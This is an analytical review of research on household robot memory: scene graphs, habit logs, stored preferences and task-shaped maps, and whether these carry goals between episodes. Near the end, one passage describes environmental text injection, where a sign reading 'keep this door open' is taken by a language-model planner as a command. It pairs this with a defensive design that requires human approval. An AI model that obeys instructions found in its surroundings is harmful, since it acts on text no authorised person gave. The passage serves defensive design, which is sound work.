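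A mud wasp shows what can go wrong when unfinished work determines the next step. *Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp* (Smith, 1978) describes how the wasp adds pellets of mud to the rim of a funnel at its nest entrance, apparently to keep out parasitic wasps. When Smith made a hole that resembled an earlier stage of the nest, the wasp repeated the building sequence from that stage whether or not the nest needed it, which could produce a misshapen nest.

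Engineers use the same principle in robots. *Stigmergy*, a review of the mathematics and its uses, lists groups of robots that gather objects, sort them, or explore unfamiliar places by responding to changes other robots have made.

A household robot could have the rule "if a chair has no place setting in front of it, add one". After the power failure, it would finish the half-set table without a task state or an estimate of what it had been doing. By the mismatch test, though, the rule itself gives the robot a standing objective.

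A rule like this can't work for every task. If the robot records only the number of places, "two places" can trigger adding a plate or removing one, but not both. A robot with the rule for setting the table would undo the work of anyone clearing it. If the rule also covered whether the plates were clean, the robot could add clean plates and remove dirty ones, but it would still set for four on a night when only two people were eating.

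### Robots that record progress in their maps

More detailed memories can make unfinished work easier to recognise. In *MessyMem* (Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues, 2026), a robot adds what it learns from its own actions to a scene graph. After the robot tries to open a drawer, a vision-language model compares images from before, during and after the attempt. The scene graph can then include whether the drawer opened, what was inside and, if the attempt failed, why. The robot can try again if the gripper missed the handle, but if it pulled firmly and nothing moved, the drawer is probably locked.

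The node for a cabinet might record that the robot opened it and found a banana and a mug inside. New information replaces old values in the graph, while linked images preserve earlier views.

In simulation, the robot received 25 household tasks in a row in a kitchen with ten cabinets and kept its memory between tasks. The sequence lasted more than three hours. The table shows average task progress over 50 trials.

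| Memory | Task progress |
|---|---|
| Graph, action outcomes and linked images | 80.0% |
| Graph and action outcomes | 65.2% |
| Graph and linked images | 47.9% |
| Graph only | 49.1% |

In a separate test with locked and unlocked cabinets, progress fell from 99% to 43% when the system kept the images but not the outcomes. In the long test, the images the system retrieved had a median age of about an hour, so information from earlier tasks remained useful.

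In these tests, each task began with a new instruction, and the planner received that instruction again each time it chose an action. Each entry in the graph's "task_history" field records an action, such as "open cabinet", and whether it succeeded. It doesn't record that the robot opened the cabinet to find ketchup for someone.

The simulation planner's prompt includes one general rule, to close any container the robot has opened before moving on or finishing. If the robot stopped with a cabinet open, the graph would show that, and the rule could give the robot a reason to close it. Banwasi and colleagues didn't test that case.

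The running summary in MEM also helps a robot continue a long job. Torne and colleagues tested MEM on cleaning a kitchen and on collecting ingredients and cookware for recipes, tasks that lasted up to fifteen minutes. Removing either the summary or the recent video reduced performance. Without the video, the robot could get stuck washing the same plate because it could not tell how long it had been washing.

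A complete list of past subtasks worked much worse than the summary. When the robot failed to pick up a bowl several times, the list repeated "pick up bowl", which rarely happened in the training data. The summary changed only after the robot succeeded.

The instruction was an input throughout these tests too, and it was often detailed. One told the robot to wipe the counter, put away the mustard, put the dishes in a cabinet, and wash two particular plates. The summary could record which jobs were done, and the robot could work out the rest from the instruction. Without the instruction, a summary that mentioned only the counter and the mustard would give the robot no reason to wash the plates.

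### Knowing about a pending job isn't enough

*RoboCasa-Mem* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats *environment memory* and *process memory* as separate abilities. Environment memory covers where things are, what condition they are in, and how they relate. Process memory covers steps done and jobs still pending. The benchmark has nine simulated household tasks in which the current view isn't enough to choose the next action. In one, the robot sweetens a cup of coffee and has to pick out that cup after the sugar has dissolved.

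In these cases of perceptual aliasing, different histories lead to the same view, but the instruction is the same in each. With the half-set table, the robot also doesn't know which instruction it was following.

The researchers also built a robot system with a record for each kind of memory. Its planner used the instruction, both records and recent images to choose the next subtask. The system completed 24.2% of trials on average, compared with 16.2% for π0.5, a robot policy without these records. The largest gain was in remembering whether the robot had poured hot or cold water, where success rose from 22% to 86%.

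Neither system nor any of three other methods completed either of the two tasks that required returning to a pending job. In one task, the robot had to heat a pan, inspect some drawers, and then turn off the stove. The new system turned on the stove in every trial and inspected a drawer in 88% of them. It finished one of the two jobs in 62% of trials but never both. In the other task, the robot had to turn off a running tap after fetching a can.

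The instruction was available in all these trials, and the planner had a record designed to hold pending jobs. Chen and colleagues caution that their scores don't fully separate memory errors from movement errors. Even so, besides storing "turn off the stove", a robot evidently has to switch back to that job at the right time and carry it out.

### When object states are enough to restart a task

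A robot can use the state of objects to resume a task only if that state shows what remains to be done. An empty place at the table shows that it still needs to be set, but a robot can't see dissolved sugar, so it can't tell by looking whether the sugar has been added.

The states also have to indicate a next step, though not necessarily a single goal. If two places are set and the goal might be four or six, the robot should add a third either way. It can wait until four places are set to decide between the two goals. Setting and clearing the table require different next steps, so the robot needs another clue to distinguish them before it moves anything. It also needs evidence of where to stop, such as the number of chairs or clean plates.

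Even when the next step is clear, the robot needs a mechanism that acts on it. This could be a fixed rule, as in the wasp, or a program that adopts the goals it infers, as in RLSP. A planner that acts only on new instructions will leave the table half set, however detailed its map is.

Finally, someone must still want the work done. As with the dirty plates in the sink, the robot can't tell from the half-set table whether a resident told it to stop, so it would need a record of the instruction or a chance to ask.

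## When does remembering habits become remembering what people want?

A robot with no unfinished work can also acquire a goal by treating what people usually do as what they want done. Suppose a resident drinks coffee at a desk most mornings, and the robot logs where the mug is. The log can turn into a goal in four steps. The table shows what happens to each entry if the robot finds the mug in the kitchen on the 21st morning.

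| Step | Stored entry | Robot's response | Mismatch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting | "Mug on desk, Monday, 9:00" | Adds a new sighting | World state |
| Regularity | "On the desk at 9:00 on 18 of 20 mornings" | Changes the count to 18 of 21 | World state |
| Rule | "The mug belongs on the desk at 9:00" | Keeps the rule | Depends on the reader |
| Action | "Put the mug on the desk at 9:00" | Carries the mug to the desk | Objective |

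Remembering habits becomes remembering what people want when the robot stores a rule about where something should go, such as a mug. A robot that only answers questions could use the rule to tell a guest where the mug goes. The rule becomes an objective when a program detects the mug in the kitchen and moves it to where it belongs.

If a robot sees a mug on the desk on 18 mornings out of 20, it can conclude that the mug is usually there, but not that the mug belongs there. The resident may like having it on the desk, or may keep forgetting to take it back to the kitchen.

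Software can turn observations of a person directly into rules for a robot, without first recording them as habits. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), a model observes a person's activities at a desk and writes these rules. Each rule pairs a visible event with an action of the form "pick up this object and place it there", so it cannot record that the person merely tends to do something. The model's instructions supply the general aims, such as bringing objects the person may need next, and the observations determine only which objects and when.

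### A forecast used as a target

The clearest case of a habit turning into an objective is an early system by Patel and Chernova (2022), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*. It forecasts where people will move their belongings, and the robot then moves them there first. The method has two parts:

Φ(*X*ₜ, *t*) → *X̂*ₜ₊δ

Ψ(*X*ₜ, *X̂*ₜ₊δ) → *R*

Φ takes the current arrangement of objects *X*ₜ and the time *t*, and predicts the arrangement a little later. Ψ compares the two arrangements and returns *R*, the list of moves that would turn the first into the second. Suppose the cereal is in the cupboard at 7:30 and Φ predicts that it will be on the table by 8:00. Ψ then returns one move, from cupboard to table. The forecast will be wrong if the resident skips breakfast, but Ψ uses it as a target, and no step between Φ and Ψ checks whether anyone wants the cereal.

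Φ is a neural network that works on a scene graph in which each object has one edge to whatever it is in or on. It estimates the probability that each possible edge will exist 10 minutes later. Running it three times, with each forecast as the input to the next run, gives a forecast for half an hour ahead. The software then picks the most likely location for each object.

To train and test the network, Patel and Chernova created a dataset called HOMER. They asked 21 people when they would do everyday activities such as breakfast and laundry, and collected step-by-step scripts for the activities from 23 people. They combined these into five simulated households, each with four rooms and 108 objects. They trained the network on 50 days in a household and tested it on 10 new days. A move counted as correct if the resident would have made it without the robot, so the score measures how well the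 robot matches the resident's habits.

The next table gives the results for a 30-minute forecast. The first three columns cover objects that the resident used in that time.

| Method | Moved correctly | Moved to the wrong place | Missed | Unused objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Chernova's network | 40.5% | 3.8% | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| Daily and hourly cycles | 29.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% | 4.7% |
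| Overall frequency of each location | 23.0% | 16.2% | 60.8% | 8.9% |

The last column matters more than it seems because most objects are unused at any moment. If a resident uses 5 of the 108 objects in half an hour, then at these rates the network would move about two of them correctly and would needlessly move almost one of the other 103.

The researchers also tried the method on a real robot, which took out cereal, milk and a bowl before breakfast and cleared up afterwards. If the person skipped breakfast, the robot put everything back once the usual time had passed, so its target lasted only as long as the forecast. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that the robot might clear the table too early if someone ate slowly, and that it could not confirm an uncertain guess with the user.

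### When the resident reacts

*Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) presents the successor system, SLaTe-PRO. Some behaviour gives no advance clues, so even with a complete record of the past, the system could do no better than chance on some choices, such as cereal or oatmeal. The robot can ask the user a limited number of questions a day, such as "will you have cereal for breakfast today?", but only when the answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty by more than a set amount. On a more varied version of HOMER, the earlier method had an F1 score of 0.43. SLaTe-PRO reached 0.57 with information about the user's current activity, and 0.60 when it could also ask questions.

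This kind of forecast doesn't require anything like an understanding of the resident. In *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026) counted which activities and objects had followed which others. Counting alone scored 0.72 on their version of the task, compared with 0.74 for SLaTe-PRO. Adding a language model for uncertain cases brought the score to 0.73. This combined version took 8 seconds to train, while SLaTe-PRO took more than three hours.

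Gonzalez and colleagues also note that a log contains movements that aren't part of any routine. They built a noisier dataset in which a dog might push a cup across the room or a toddler might drop a spoon on the floor. A robot that learned these movements as habits would waste some time if it used its forecasts only to search for things, but if it used them to decide where things should go, it might put a spoon on the floor.

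Four years after their first system, Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, identified a fault in how researchers had tested such robots. The simulated residents followed the same schedule whatever the robot did, whereas a real resident who wants yoghurt has to put away the cereal the robot has set out. The paper therefore measures a robot's benefit as Δ*V* − Δ*C*, where Δ*V* is the change in the value of the goals that get done and Δ*C* is the change in total effort, both compared with what would have happened without the robot. Setting out unwanted cereal has a negative benefit by this measure because it adds effort and no value.

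When a language model played a resident who adapted to the robot, the older methods performed far worse, and some created more work than they saved. The researchers' new system, GAP, did much better. It tries to infer the resident's goals instead of copying the next predicted action.

Patel and Chernova also note that the older methods treat all of a person's actions as equally burdensome. Someone who enjoys making coffee every morning would lose that pleasure if a robot forecast the habit perfectly and made the coffee first. A correct forecast, or even a correct inference about the resident's goal, doesn't show that the resident wants the robot to take over.

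### Learning from examples and requests

Other systems start from more direct evidence of what a person wants. TidyBot (2023) uses a language model to turn a few examples of where a person's things go into general rules. From two examples of cups on the top shelf, it might infer that all drinkware goes there. The examples are meant to show the robot what to do, so they give it more reason to act than a log does. The rule can still cover things the person never had in mind.

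TidyBot and most later systems assume that every object in front of them needs a place. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) adds the option "unplaced" to the list of surfaces. Its system, APOLLO, trains a small model on earlier arrangements by the same person in the same room. The model gives a probability to each surface and to "unplaced". If the top two options are less than 5 points apart, the threshold used in the paper's tests, APOLLO passes the decision to a language model. It would do so, for example, with 46% for a shelf and 43% for "unplaced".

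On PARSEC, a benchmark where every object has a place, APOLLO put 61% of objects where the person had, compared with 44% for a version of TidyBot that learned from one randomly chosen arrangement. A harder test included objects that the person wanted left unplaced. The small model recognised 56% of those but correctly placed only 17% of the others. A language model alone recognised fewer (22%) but correctly placed more (30%). APOLLO fell between them, at 47% and 25%. A language model generated the preferences in this test, and the researchers adjusted how often objects stayed unplaced, so the figures are weak evidence of performance in real homes.

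"Unplaced" is also a guess about what the person wants, not a sign that the robot is uncertain. When APOLLO is uncertain, it queries a language model rather than the resident.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates preferences from the map more strictly. Each user has a profile, a text file of habits, preferences, prohibitions and personal belongings. A separate scene file describes places and their contents. Dialogue changes the profile, and observations change the scene file. The software is meant to save only facts that will hold in future sessions. When a user called Bob says he takes his charger everywhere and needs to leave by five today, the profile stores the charger habit but not the departure time.

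In one test, the robot had to make sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. In another, it had to consider the weather and pack for an outing, with items such as a cap, an umbrella and a charger. The researchers counted how many subtasks it chose correctly.

| Test | What the robot had | Correct subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Full instructions in the request | 24 of 24 |
| Sandwich | A preference from an earlier conversation, before a restart | 24 of 24 |
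| Sandwich | A preference that the user had since revised | 20 of 24 |
| Packing | The user's profile | 16 of 16 |
| Packing | The same information without personal habits | 16 of 20 |
| Packing | Two users' profiles, with a request from one | 16 of 18 |

In the no-habit test, general knowledge was enough for the robot to choose correctly four times out of five without knowing anyone's habits. The last row reports a test of whether the profiles stay isolated. The planner receives everyone's profile with an instruction to apply only the requester's, so keeping them separate depends on a language model following that instruction.

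In another trial, a vegetarian user asked for food, and the scene file listed a carrot under a lid. The robot lifted the lid and found meat. It replaced "carrot" with "meat" in the scene file, kept the dietary entry in the other file, and declined to serve anything. The dietary entry is worded as a fact, "vegetarian; does not eat meat", but the planner used it to limit what the robot could serve. Even with this entry, the robot had nothing to do until the user asked for food.

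### A routine with a missing cause

Someone who states a preference can explain it, but a record of movements may omit the one fact that explains them. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* demonstrates this in simulation. One resident falls ill, stays home for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. During the illness, a glass normally kept in the kitchen tends to be on the bedroom nightstand. Nobody tells the robot about the illness. It is asked where objects are, and may look in up to three rooms to answer each question.

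The researchers compared five kinds of memory:

- *Last-seen* lists every room where the robot has found an object, most recent first, and uses no language model.
- *History only* gives a language model the dated sightings of the object.
- *History and notes* adds written notes, which the model revises every night.
- The *claim store* keeps only notes, each with a condition under which it should hold.
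- The *playbook* also keeps only notes, and merges and rewrites them.

The first two result columns below cover 2,480 questions per method in ten households over 31 days. The last two show how many percentage points first-room accuracy fell on the first day of each illness. They come from three households over 50 days and count only objects that changed rooms.

| Memory | Right in first room | Found within three rooms | Fall, first illness | Fall, second illness |
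|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and notes | 85.6% | 96.6% | 57 | 29 |
| History only | 85.2% | 95.9% | 47 | 25 |
| Last-seen | 82.1% | 95.0% | 59 | 31 |
| Claim store | 77.0% | 86.9% | 51 | 48 |
| Playbook | 76.0% | 85.3% | 66 | 63 |

The simple list beat both memories that kept only notes, partly because it updated after every room while the notes changed once a night. With nightly updates, the list did about as well as the claim store at finding objects in the first room. Adding notes to the full history made no measurable difference.

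When the illness returned, the three methods with stored sightings lost about half as much accuracy as they had the first time, and the other two lost nearly as much. To find out why, the researchers replayed the runs and deleted every sighting from the first illness as it arrived. The last-seen list then fell by 61 points at the second illness instead of 31, so its whole improvement had come from those sightings. The history-only method fell by 33 points instead of 25, and the history-and-notes method also lost part of its improvement, but the uncertainty in both changes was larger than the changes. The day-32 figures rest on only 4 to 11 questions per household.

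A week after the resident recovered, the three note-writing methods held 426 notes that placed an object where it had gone during the illness, but none of them mentioned the illness. The condition was a time of day in 238 notes, "always" in 133, a person being at home in 12, and something else in 43.

The language model could use the cause when it was told. In eight extra runs, the researchers told the history-and-notes robot on the night before the illness that a resident was sick and staying home. The robot predicted where that person's things would go, and for 47 of the next day's 59 questions about them, the answer was in a room it had named. But in seven of the eight runs, the robot dropped the cause when it later revised its notes. In one, it saw the resident in the office once, dropped the idea that he was unwell, and in the same revision recorded his glass on the nightstand as a standing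 fact.

The dated sightings contain nothing about illness either. They help because a robot that is searching can try an old location without knowing why the object was there, and a wrong guess only means a trip to another room. A robot that moves things needs to know why the object was there. If it treated "the glass is always on the nightstand" as a rule for tidying, it would carry a healthy resident's glass to the bedroom. The study didn't test for that mistake because its robots only searched, but 133 of the notes were worded in a way that could cause it.

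### Habits that nobody chose

Even without an illness, people have many reasons for where they put things. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, asked 63 people to arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. Routine was one of four considerations they measured, alongside practical fit, keeping related things together, and where others would expect to find something. In written comments about placement, 60% mentioned practical fit and 30% mentioned routine. Others mentioned appearance or personal limits such as height.

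One participant put several items on the coffee table because they didn't belong in the living room. A robot that learned from the final arrangement would wrongly record the coffee table as their place. RLSP could make a similar mistake, since it infers what people want from how they leave a room.

People also disagreed widely. The average overlap between two participants' arrangements was 0.27, roughly what they would get by putting four out of ten objects in the same place. A robot therefore can't rely on a single standard of tidiness.

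It may still not need to learn every habit. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, 200 people rated how fixed the places of 15 objects were in their homes, from 1 for random to 5 for fixed. The researchers' search method, PerSim, combines two forecasts of which room an object is in. One applies to everybody, and the other depends on the resident's scores on a personality questionnaire. The personal forecast gets the weight

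α = (4.3 − ρ) / 0.5

limited to between 0 and 1, where ρ is the average rating for the object. An object rated 4.05 gets equal parts of both forecasts. Anything rated 4.3 or more, such as a toothbrush, gets only the general one.

On simulated data, the personal forecast lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for the most fixed objects but raised it by about 2 points for the middle group and 13.2 points for the least fixed. The mixture reduced a measure of search effort by 7.8% overall. When people compared the two forecasts without knowing which was which, they chose the personal one less than half the time, at 36.3% for the least fixed objects and 28.4% for the most fixed, excluding ties.

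These results are about finding things, and the advice may not apply to tidying. Personal information helped most with objects such as chargers, which have no settled place. Knowing that a resident tends to leave the charger in the bedroom helps a robot find it, but someone who leaves it in several rooms has given little sign of wanting it in any of them. Personal information added nothing for the toothbrush, yet there is much better reason to think the toothbrush belongs where it is.

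### One mug and two residents

A household log may also mix the habits of several people. If one resident hangs the mug on a hook and another leaves it on the desk, the robot may record that the mug is on the hook half the time, which describes neither person's habit. A tidying robot that picks the more common location would follow whoever handled the mug more often, and could switch to the other location after that person spends a week on holiday.

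Separate profiles help when a request comes from one person. They don't settle where a shared mug should go, because each profile may contain a clear, lasting preference for a different place. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes a method for such conflicts. The software uses the robot's current and past observations to generate arguments about the task and each user, then weighs them to select one preference. In the paper's example, one person wants the robot to move quickly and another wants it to move slowly. The method chooses between preferences for an action but doesn't decide which action the robot should take.

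Someone can also have a stake in a decision without appearing in the log. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark of household situations in which people's values conflict, requires each scenario to list everyone the robot's immediate decision materially affects. For the mug, that might include a parent who never touches it but wants hot drinks kept out of a toddler's reach. The log would omit this parent because it would record only the people who move the mug.

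### What a question can settle

Asking people is the most direct way to tell what they want from what they habitually do, but it takes their time. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that shares the view from a person's smart glasses and asks about objects during everyday activities. Eighteen people tidied objects in a simulated home under three arrangements: they taught the robot on their own initiative, it asked questions afterwards, or it asked during the task. Eleven preferred being asked during the task. They could answer about things in front of them, though some found that the questions interrupted what they were doing. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three arrangements.

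The wording of the question also matters. In one of the paper's examples, the robot asks someone drinking water what they usually drink from that cup. The answer would still describe a habit, though more reliably than the robot could infer it from a few sightings. To learn whether it should act, the robot would have to ask something like "Would you like me to bring this cup to your desk every morning?" A yes would give it a standing goal that a particular person chose and can cancel.

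That answer can go out of date as well. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible Personalisation* that people's feedback can be contradictory and change over time. They also note that relying entirely on explicit settings takes effort and disadvantages people with less time or technical confidence. A resident who gives up coffee may never think to tell the robot. A log of where the mug is at 9:00 would normally show the change within a few weeks, but not if the robot keeps putting the mug on the desk.

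## How do past tasks affect what a map contains?

A robot's tasks can affect its map even if the robot never moves anything, by determining what the map treats as an object. To move a piano, a robot can treat it as one large object. To play the piano, it needs the position of every key, and to tune it, the positions of the strings and tuning pins. *Clio* (Maggio, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that the right level of detail depends on the task.

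The Clio system receives a list of tasks in ordinary language before it starts mapping, then builds a 3D scene graph with only the detail those tasks need. The list can cover a single deployment or everything the robot is expected to do in its lifetime.

### The information bottleneck

Clio first cuts the scene into many small 3D segments without considering the tasks. To decide which segments to join into objects, it uses the *information bottleneck*, a method for compressing data while keeping what the data reveals about something else. The method looks for the grouping that minimises

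*I*(*X*; *X̃*) − β *I*(*X̃*; *Y*)

*X* is the set of segments, *X̃* the set of objects made from them, and *Y* the list of tasks. The method chooses *p*(*x̃* | *x*), the probability that segment *x* belongs to object *x̃*. *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large if the objects preserve every difference between segments, so minimising it favours merging. The second term is large if knowing which object a segment belongs to helps predict which task the segment is relevant to. β sets the weight of this task information relative to compression.

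One of the test scenes was an office cubicle with a pile of condiment packets. Clio stored the pile as one object when the task list included "get condiment packets", but divided it by type of sauce when the list had separate tasks for hot sauce and mustard packets.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the pile has two hot sauce packets and two mustard packets, each a single segment. If the only task is to get condiments, all four are equally relevant, so no grouping preserves any task information. Now suppose each sauce has its own task, and each packet is 90% relevant to its own sauce's task and 10% relevant to the other. Keeping the sauces separate then preserves 0.53 bits of task information. The table gives the value of the whole expression with β = 3, and the lowest value in each column is best.

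| Grouping | *I*(*X*; *X̃*) | One task for all condiments | One task for each sauce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate packets | 2 bits | 2 | 0.41 |
| Two objects, one for each sauce | 1 bit | 1 | −0.59 |
| One pile | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

Clio merges neighbouring clusters step by step instead of trying every grouping. To search memories, STaR later adopted the same formula for scoring merges and the same stopping rule. Clio estimates relevance by comparing the CLIP embedding of each segment with that of each task. If a segment scores below 0.23 for every task, Clio treats it as irrelevant and assigns it to a "null task".

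In an office scan, Clio reduced 1,883 segments to 49 objects while running live. It found 55% of the 33 objects that the tasks required, compared with 24% for ConceptGraphs, which stored 751 objects. But a search of the original, ungrouped segments found 70%, so the grouping lost some useful objects. In the cubicle, though, Clio found 89% of the objects, compared with 72% for the ungrouped segments and 44% for ConceptGraphs.

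Deleting irrelevant objects from a finished map didn't have the same benefit. This filtering can remove a pile of packets but can't split it into individual packets. With ConceptGraphs, it reduced the share of office objects found from 24% to 19%.

### Newer maps built around tasks

Several later systems build on this idea. *Bayesian Fields* (Maggio and Carlone, 2025) applies the same objective to Gaussian maps and gives each Gaussian a probability of being relevant to each listed task. *ASHiTA* (2025) breaks high-level tasks into subtasks linked to particular parts of the scene graph.

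Tasks can also change how a map divides space. Tonetti, Kneip and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-SG*, give the example of an airport, where a passenger transporter needs to distinguish the departure gates, while a cleaning robot needs to distinguish the dining and shopping areas. Their system chooses the most probable set of region labels *L*:

*L*\* = arg max *P*(*L* | *Z*, *E*₀, *T*)

A language model uses the kind of environment (*E*₀) and the task (*T*) to propose which regions to expect, what objects they contain and which regions are next to each other. The software then labels each place in the map by combining these expectations with the robot's sensor data (*Z*).

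The researchers demonstrated this with one recorded path through a simulated apartment and three different tasks. For a property listing, the map had ordinary rooms such as a kitchen and bedrooms. For hospitality, it merged the living and dining rooms into one guest area. For a task about plumbing faults, gas leaks and electrical overloads, its regions included a "Kitchen Sink and Stove Appliance Zone". The underlying places and visual features were the same each time, so the software could divide the apartment again for a new task.

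Prior-SG also labelled regions more accurately than Clio when both used the same fixed categories. In a real train station, its mean intersection over union was 57.9%, compared with 23.2% for Clio. That test didn't measure whether the regions helped a robot complete a task.

*FOUND-IT* (Maggio, Gorlo and colleagues, 2026), the main successor to Clio from the same research group, no longer needs a task list in advance. It stores selected images with an embedding for each, and forms objects only when someone asks for them. In one test, the researchers arranged 45 metal washers in the shape of a heart. A search for "heart" produced one object, and a search for "washer" produced 45.

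On Clio's three annotated scenes, FOUND-IT found 89%, 66% and 70% of the objects, while Clio running live found 89%, 35% and 55%. However, the researchers gave FOUND-IT a hint about the level of detail by rewording some requests, for example adding "pile of" where the correct answer was a whole pile.

### What the map reveals, and what it leaves out

A map built around tasks contains evidence of those tasks. Separate entries for hot sauce and mustard suggest that someone wanted them separately, and a "Kitchen Sink and Stove Appliance Zone" suggests a maintenance job. FOUND-IT leaves a more direct record because it saves each object it finds in a cache. After a month in a home, the cache could list many of the things residents had asked for. Storing only surprising moments also makes a memory selective, but that selection depends on changes in the surroundings, whereas a Clio map depends on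 what someone planned to do.

A map built for a list of tasks can be less useful for a new one. *DualMap* (2025) points out that searching a Clio map for something outside its task list requires extra reconstruction. Yuan and colleagues add that changing the list means regrouping every segment. The map can also lose detail that a listed task needs. Maggio and Chang's team acknowledge that Clio may merge a fork and a knife because both are relevant to setting a table, although the robot has to put them in different places.

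Mapping without a task in mind also has drawbacks. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) reports nine real-world experiments in which DAAAM built its map before it received a task. Its captions were descriptive but generic, and it succeeded only 22.2% of the time when it later searched the map for what the task required. Some failures occurred because the map lacked the details needed to tell similar objects apart. Others came from missed detections or hidden objects, and knowing the task in advance might not have prevented those.

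Designers often can't predict which details will matter, so Rotondi and colleagues recommend storing rich information in a compact form and turning it into named attributes only on request. FOUND-IT's stored images serve this purpose and make the map less dependent on its first tasks, although FOUND-IT's cache still reflects past requests.

### Does a map shaped by tasks carry their goals?

Past tasks can limit later plans. If a map built for earlier tasks stores condiment packets as a single pile, a planner that relies on the map can't direct the robot to one packet of hot sauce.

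Past tasks can also influence how a planner interprets a vague instruction. Suppose a robot mapped a desk for "get textbooks" and "clean backpacks", and someone later tells it to sort out the desk. If the map contains only books and backpacks, the planner may plan for those and ignore the dirty cups that are also on the desk. The old tasks would then shape the new goal, but the robot would still need the new instruction before it acted.

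The grouping does not itself make the robot act. In Maggio and colleagues' trials of Clio on a four-legged robot, operators first steered the robot around to build the map, then told it which objects to pick up. It chose the wrong object from the map once in 21 attempts. By the mismatch test, the pile of packets is world state. If someone spread the packets across the desk, the map would have to change to stay accurate, and no part of Clio would make the robot push them back together.

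The map also contains too little information to specify the old goal. Maggio and colleagues note in FOUND-IT that CLIP tends to treat a sentence as a collection of words, so adding "get" to an object's name generally does no harm. Clio would therefore probably build much the same map whether the robot had to fetch the packets, count them or throw them away. A reader of the map could infer from the grouping which objects mattered, but not what the robot was supposed to do with them.

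The task list is more likely than the map to carry a goal. Sentences such as "clean backpacks" have to remain available during mapping because Clio uses them whenever it groups new segments. Clio only compares them with camera images, but a language-model planner given the same list might treat every line as a job to do.

### Graphs that track only one task's objects

Some robots now feed a task-specific graph directly into the network that controls their movements. In *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained such networks by *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to reproduce demonstrated actions.

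A language model first lists the relevant nouns in the task description. Only objects that match the list get a node in the graph. Each node stores the object's appearance, its position in the current image, and its 3D position. When an object leaves the camera's view, the graph keeps its last 3D position, on the assumption that it hasn't moved.

In one simulated task, a robot has to open a microwave, fetch a cup, nudge the door further open and put the cup inside. Policies without the graph had trouble finding the microwave door again hundreds of steps later. Removing the positions from the graph had little effect on the first part of the task but sharply reduced success on the later parts.

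Another task, on a real robot arm, shows how the graph and the goal differ. The robot first sees either a toy giraffe or a toy chicken, and must then pick up a pineapple if it saw the giraffe or an apple if it saw the chicken. Policies without memory tended to choose a fruit at random. The graph recorded which animal had been there, but not the rule for which fruit to pick. The policy had learned that rule from 300 demonstrations, and a policy trained on different demonstrations could use the same graph to pick the apple after seeing the giraffe.

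The software starts a new graph in each episode. If a robot kept the old graph, that graph would contain only the objects that mattered for the old task. If a later task needed a spoon and the old one hadn't, the robot would have to search for one.

### Permissions and unconfirmed reports

Some maps contain information that no camera could supply. In *AVALON* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), people give a robot a floor plan and notes about a building before its first trip. The software turns the floor plan into a graph of places and the routes between them, with three separate fields for each place or route.

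| Field | Possible values | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical condition | Unknown, clear or blocked | The robot, using evidence from that location |
| Description | Any text | Users and the robot |
| Permission | Allowed or forbidden | Authorised users only |

Keeping the fields separate matters when they conflict. The robot may not go through a forbidden doorway even if it sees that the doorway is clear, and it has to stop at a blocked doorway even if it is allowed through.

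A permission is a rule, so an observation can't show that it is false. If a resident has marked the nursery as forbidden and a child carries the robot inside, the robot should leave the room and keep the nursery marked as forbidden. In that respect a permission works like an objective, and it can last through many episodes. But it doesn't require the robot to do anything, so a robot that stays on its charging dock all week complies with it.

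The published version of AVALON uses people's route preferences, but Xia and colleagues leave parsing and enforcing structured rules to future work. Marking a nursery as "forbidden" on the map would keep the robot out only if the route-planning software enforced the rule.

People can also report changes, such as a cart in a doorway. AVALON stores the report as unconfirmed and doesn't mark the doorway as blocked. If the robot's current route uses the doorway, checking it becomes a sensing objective, meaning the robot has to find out whether the report is right. Otherwise, the robot leaves the report unchecked until a later task needs that doorway.

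A report from Monday could therefore give the robot something to check on Wednesday, even if Wednesday's instruction doesn't mention the cart. This is closer to a stored goal than anything in Clio's grouping. But the robot checks only if someone sends it through the doorway again, and only because AVALON has a rule for checking reports.

Xia and colleagues tested this in five trips through an office. Each time, a user reported a cart at the entrance to a room, and the robot found the doorway clear, recorded that, and reached its destination. The trials show that AVALON doesn't simply accept what people report, but they don't show how it responds when a cart really is in the way.

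### Written instructions in the robot's surroundings

Buildings also contain written instructions, such as a note on a fridge about watering the plants, and a robot may record them as part of the scene. Reading such text is often useful. Yuan and colleagues, for example, want a warehouse robot to use a printed "FRAGILE" label to work out which shelf a box should go on. But a planner may treat the text as a command.

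Suppose movers leave a sign on the front door that reads "keep this door open", and the robot stores the entry "a sign on the door says to keep it open". The entry is accurate, but a language-model planner that later reads it might open the door at night, especially if a summary has dropped the mention of the sign.

As a safeguard, a robot using AVALON's fields could store text it reads on a wall only in the description field, and an authorised person would have to approve that text before it became a rule or a task. The planner would also have to treat descriptions differently from rules and tasks. If it receives all the fields as one block of text, it may still follow the text from the wall as an instruction.

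## How could one test whether a goal has survived between episodes?

If a robot returns to a half-finished job in a new episode, the goal could have come from its task state, its map, a standing objective in its software, or a stored preference. Researchers could tell these sources apart by interrupting a task and then removing or replacing each one.

### Interrupting a robot at a half-set table

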